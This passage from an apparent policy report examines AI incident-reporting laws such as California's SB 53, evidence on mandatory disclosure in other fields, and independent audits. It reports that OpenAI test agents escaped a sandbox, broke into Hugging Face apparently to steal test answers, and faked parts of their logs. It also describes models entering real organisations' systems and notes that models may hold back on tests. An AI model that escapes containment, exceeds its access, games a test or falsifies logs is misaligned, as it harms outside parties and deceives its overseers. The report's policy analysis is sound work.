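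The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it combined the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks. Even the best framework scored well below that. A company could fairly object that AI is too new for standards borrowed from older industries, but these practices were already in AI companies' own frameworks.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness more generally by checking whether developers disclose 100 items about their models, such as training data and known risks. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because companies gave the researchers information they hadn't published before. That suggests public scoring can make companies more open. However, the average fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed many of the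 questions. IBM scored 95 on the revised questions, so a high score was still possible.

Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law. Repeating either one would be the simplest way to see whether frameworks have improved under it.

The early signs aren't encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, July 2026). SB 53 may help outsiders notice when a company drops such a promise, but it doesn't stop the company from dropping it.

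### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

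This is close to the kind of event that incident reporting is supposed to reveal. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The legal answer is less clear than Snow suggested. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the attack against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm such as injury or death, which rules them out. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and it has three elements:

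- **Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show than it was when Snow testified.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that. It covers deception in a test meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met.
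- **A materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest element to prove, because the attack injured nobody and cost little. On the other side, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the law's own routes to catastrophe, and this was a small example of one.

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it didn't have to report. That is a serious weakness in a reporting rule, because officials need the report to judge how dangerous the event was. Arnold and Llerena likewise point out that the law requires a company to know how dangerous an event was before reporting it.

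The combined bills would probably have covered the attack. Utah's HB 286, Illinois's HB 4705 and the March version of Tennessee's bill also treated a loss of control as reportable if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI had clearly lost control of agents that were breaking into another company's servers, so it couldn't have avoided reporting the attack by denying that the agents had deceived it, though it could still have disputed the level of risk.

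If OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 July, a report would have been due by 5 August under Utah's 15-day deadline, or by 24 July under a 72-hour deadline like those in New York and Illinois. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If that activity had also met Utah's definition, a report might have reached the state in June, weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Too little is public about the May activity to know whether it met the definition.

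The report would have added little to what OpenAI told the public voluntarily, because the law requires little more than a date and a short description. A company could comply without disclosing what Arnold and Llerena say people most wanted to know in July, including how hard it was to escape the environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

### Other incidents, and what the disclosures changed

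OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to check its own records. At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs because of the Hugging Face incident. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), it found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Its models had treated the systems of real organisations as part of the exercise and entered them. Anthropic halted the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the cases.

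Because another company had publicly described its own failure, Anthropic learned of a danger it hadn't noticed. This is probably the best evidence that disclosing an AI incident changes how companies act.

However, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI then explained it voluntarily, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a report that the law required. A confidential report to California might never have reached Anthropic. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is sensible, because such a report could help an attacker. But officials could still warn other developers to check whether their test environments were really isolated, without naming the company or giving technical details.

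Voluntary disclosure can also miss incidents. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover it.

| Incident | How it became public | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under Utah's HB 286? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The state says no, but the text is arguable | Probably |
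| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic, after searching its logs | No | Doubtful, because the models didn't escape from anything |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | Reuters, months later | No | Only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The Anthropic cases show that a wider definition of "loss of control" would still miss some incidents worth knowing about. The models did roughly what they were told to do in the test, and people made the mistake. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or reveals a security failure. Any of these criteria would cover the three cases. They would also produce many more reports, which is reasonable if each one is short.

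The summer's disclosures also quickly affected politics. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). By November the state had announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

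California legislators kept seeking AI safeguards after passing SB 53, although some critics of the combined bills had feared that a disclosure law would let legislators treat the problem as solved. The Assembly's privacy committee reviewed SB 53 in October, less than ten months after it took effect. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes legislators there questioning AI executives and asking for more safeguards. But SB 53 did little to prompt this, because the information that alarmed the legislators came from outside its reporting system.

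### Is there any evidence that such plans protect children?

None of the combined bills took effect, so nobody can measure what their child protection plans would have done. The closest comparison is social media in Europe, where large platforms have had to assess risks to children for several years. No study seems to have shown that these assessments reduced harm.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks every year, including risks to minors, and to take steps against them. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Campaign groups complained that the reports contained little data on whether the safeguards worked, so readers couldn't tell whether children had become safer.

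In the UK, the Online Safety Act required services that children are likely to use to complete a children's risk assessment by July 2025. Rules on age checks and harmful content came into force the same month. If British children now see less content about self-harm, the age checks could explain it as well as the assessments.

In one European case, a risk assessment rule did change a product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission demanded the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch, opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days and later promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU. Because the assessment was missing, officials could act quickly without having to prove that the rewards had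 addicted anyone. But the Commission could also suspend the rewards, a power that the combined bills did not give state officials over a chatbot.

California will soon provide a better test. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators to complete a comprehensive assessment of risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also requires age verification and sets default limits on how long a child can chat. But as in Britain, researchers will have difficulty separating the effects of these measures. It would help if operators had to put the same set of test conversations about self-harm to their chatbots every few months and publish how often the replies were dangerous.

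### When disclosure has worked in other fields

Mandatory disclosure has a mixed record elsewhere. The successes tend to involve simple figures that someone other than the company can check.

Drinking water is one of the clearer successes of mandatory disclosure. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report contaminants to their customers each year, and larger suppliers have had to mail them the reports. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers couldn't switch suppliers, so the suppliers probably cut violations because they feared complaints and bad publicity.

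Publicity can matter even when the information isn't new. A 2010 law required American companies that own mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although a government website already listed them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that violations then fell by about 11% compared with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. An AI company that already publishes a framework could take it more seriously if its directors had to tell investors how well the company had followed it.

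Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data are the nearest equivalent to incident reporting. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%, a useful but small gain. That gain also relied on customers being able to protect themselves after a warning, for example by cancelling a card. People can't do much after reading that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

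Disclosure can also cause harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, whose health got worse as a result. AI developers could similarly improve their published results by testing less. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if assessing the risk creates a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

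Even well-known evidence that disclosure works may be wrong. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Regulators and academics cited the result for years. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and that illness fell by as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. AI policy is at least as vulnerable to this mistake. If incidents fell after a state passed a disclosure law, better security or a change in the models might be the cause.

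Safety plans lack most of what made the successful cases work. A water report compares a measured amount of lead with a legal limit, and federal inspectors count a mine's violations. An AI developer chooses its own tests, limits and wording, so readers can't easily rank two plans. One of California's new proposals, SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would produce better figures. According to Newsweek, it would make developers report each month how they divide their computing among reducing risk, research and serving customers, subject to independent verification. The share of computing used for safety is a crude measure of how safe a company is, but readers could at least compare two companies' figures.

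Aviation offers a better model for incident reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff about near misses and mistakes. Someone who promptly reports an accidental violation is usually protected from a penalty, and NASA's analysts send out warnings when they see a pattern. The public doesn't need to know who made the mistake. This suggests that confidentiality is a smaller problem with the AI reporting laws than the fact that they require so few reports and don't clearly make anyone responsible for warning the rest of the industry.

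It is hard to prove how many crashes the NASA system has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons at once. But the system collects reports of near misses, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports after somebody has been hurt.

### What an outside audit adds

Independent audits are the usual remedy when companies assess themselves. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. California passed two new laws on the subject in 2026.

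SB 813 creates a system for independent verification organisations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first of its kind in the country. Before the bill passed, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two kinds of audit. One checks whether a model or system complies with state law, and the other measures it against an "advanced safety standard". The second could be more valuable because its result wouldn't depend on what the company had promised.

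AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed it in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The registry should help with the lack of recognised licensing that lawyers noted in Illinois.

The two laws deal mainly with who can audit and how. SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so the companies that most need checking can decline an audit unless another law requires one, as SB 1119 does for companion chatbots.

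The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit an outside inquiry when it sets the terms. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done, and the researchers uncovered the faked logs, which the public might never have heard about otherwise. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, which a regulator would ask about first.

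How auditors are paid matters as much as what they can access. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required outside audits of pollution. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

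Illinois's SB 315 forbids a fee that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still picks the auditor, who presumably wants to be rehired the next year. California's AB 1, also introduced in December 2026, would go further by having the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Newsweek. Its sponsors include Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for the combined bills. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for letting the state choose the evaluators, though smoke from a chimney is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

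No auditor could catch everything. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, since the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. An annual audit can also miss models that a company trains, uses internally and replaces between visits. Auditors also rely heavily on a company's records. OpenAI's agents had altered some of their own logs, so an auditor who trusted those logs could have reported in good faith that nothing unusual had happened.
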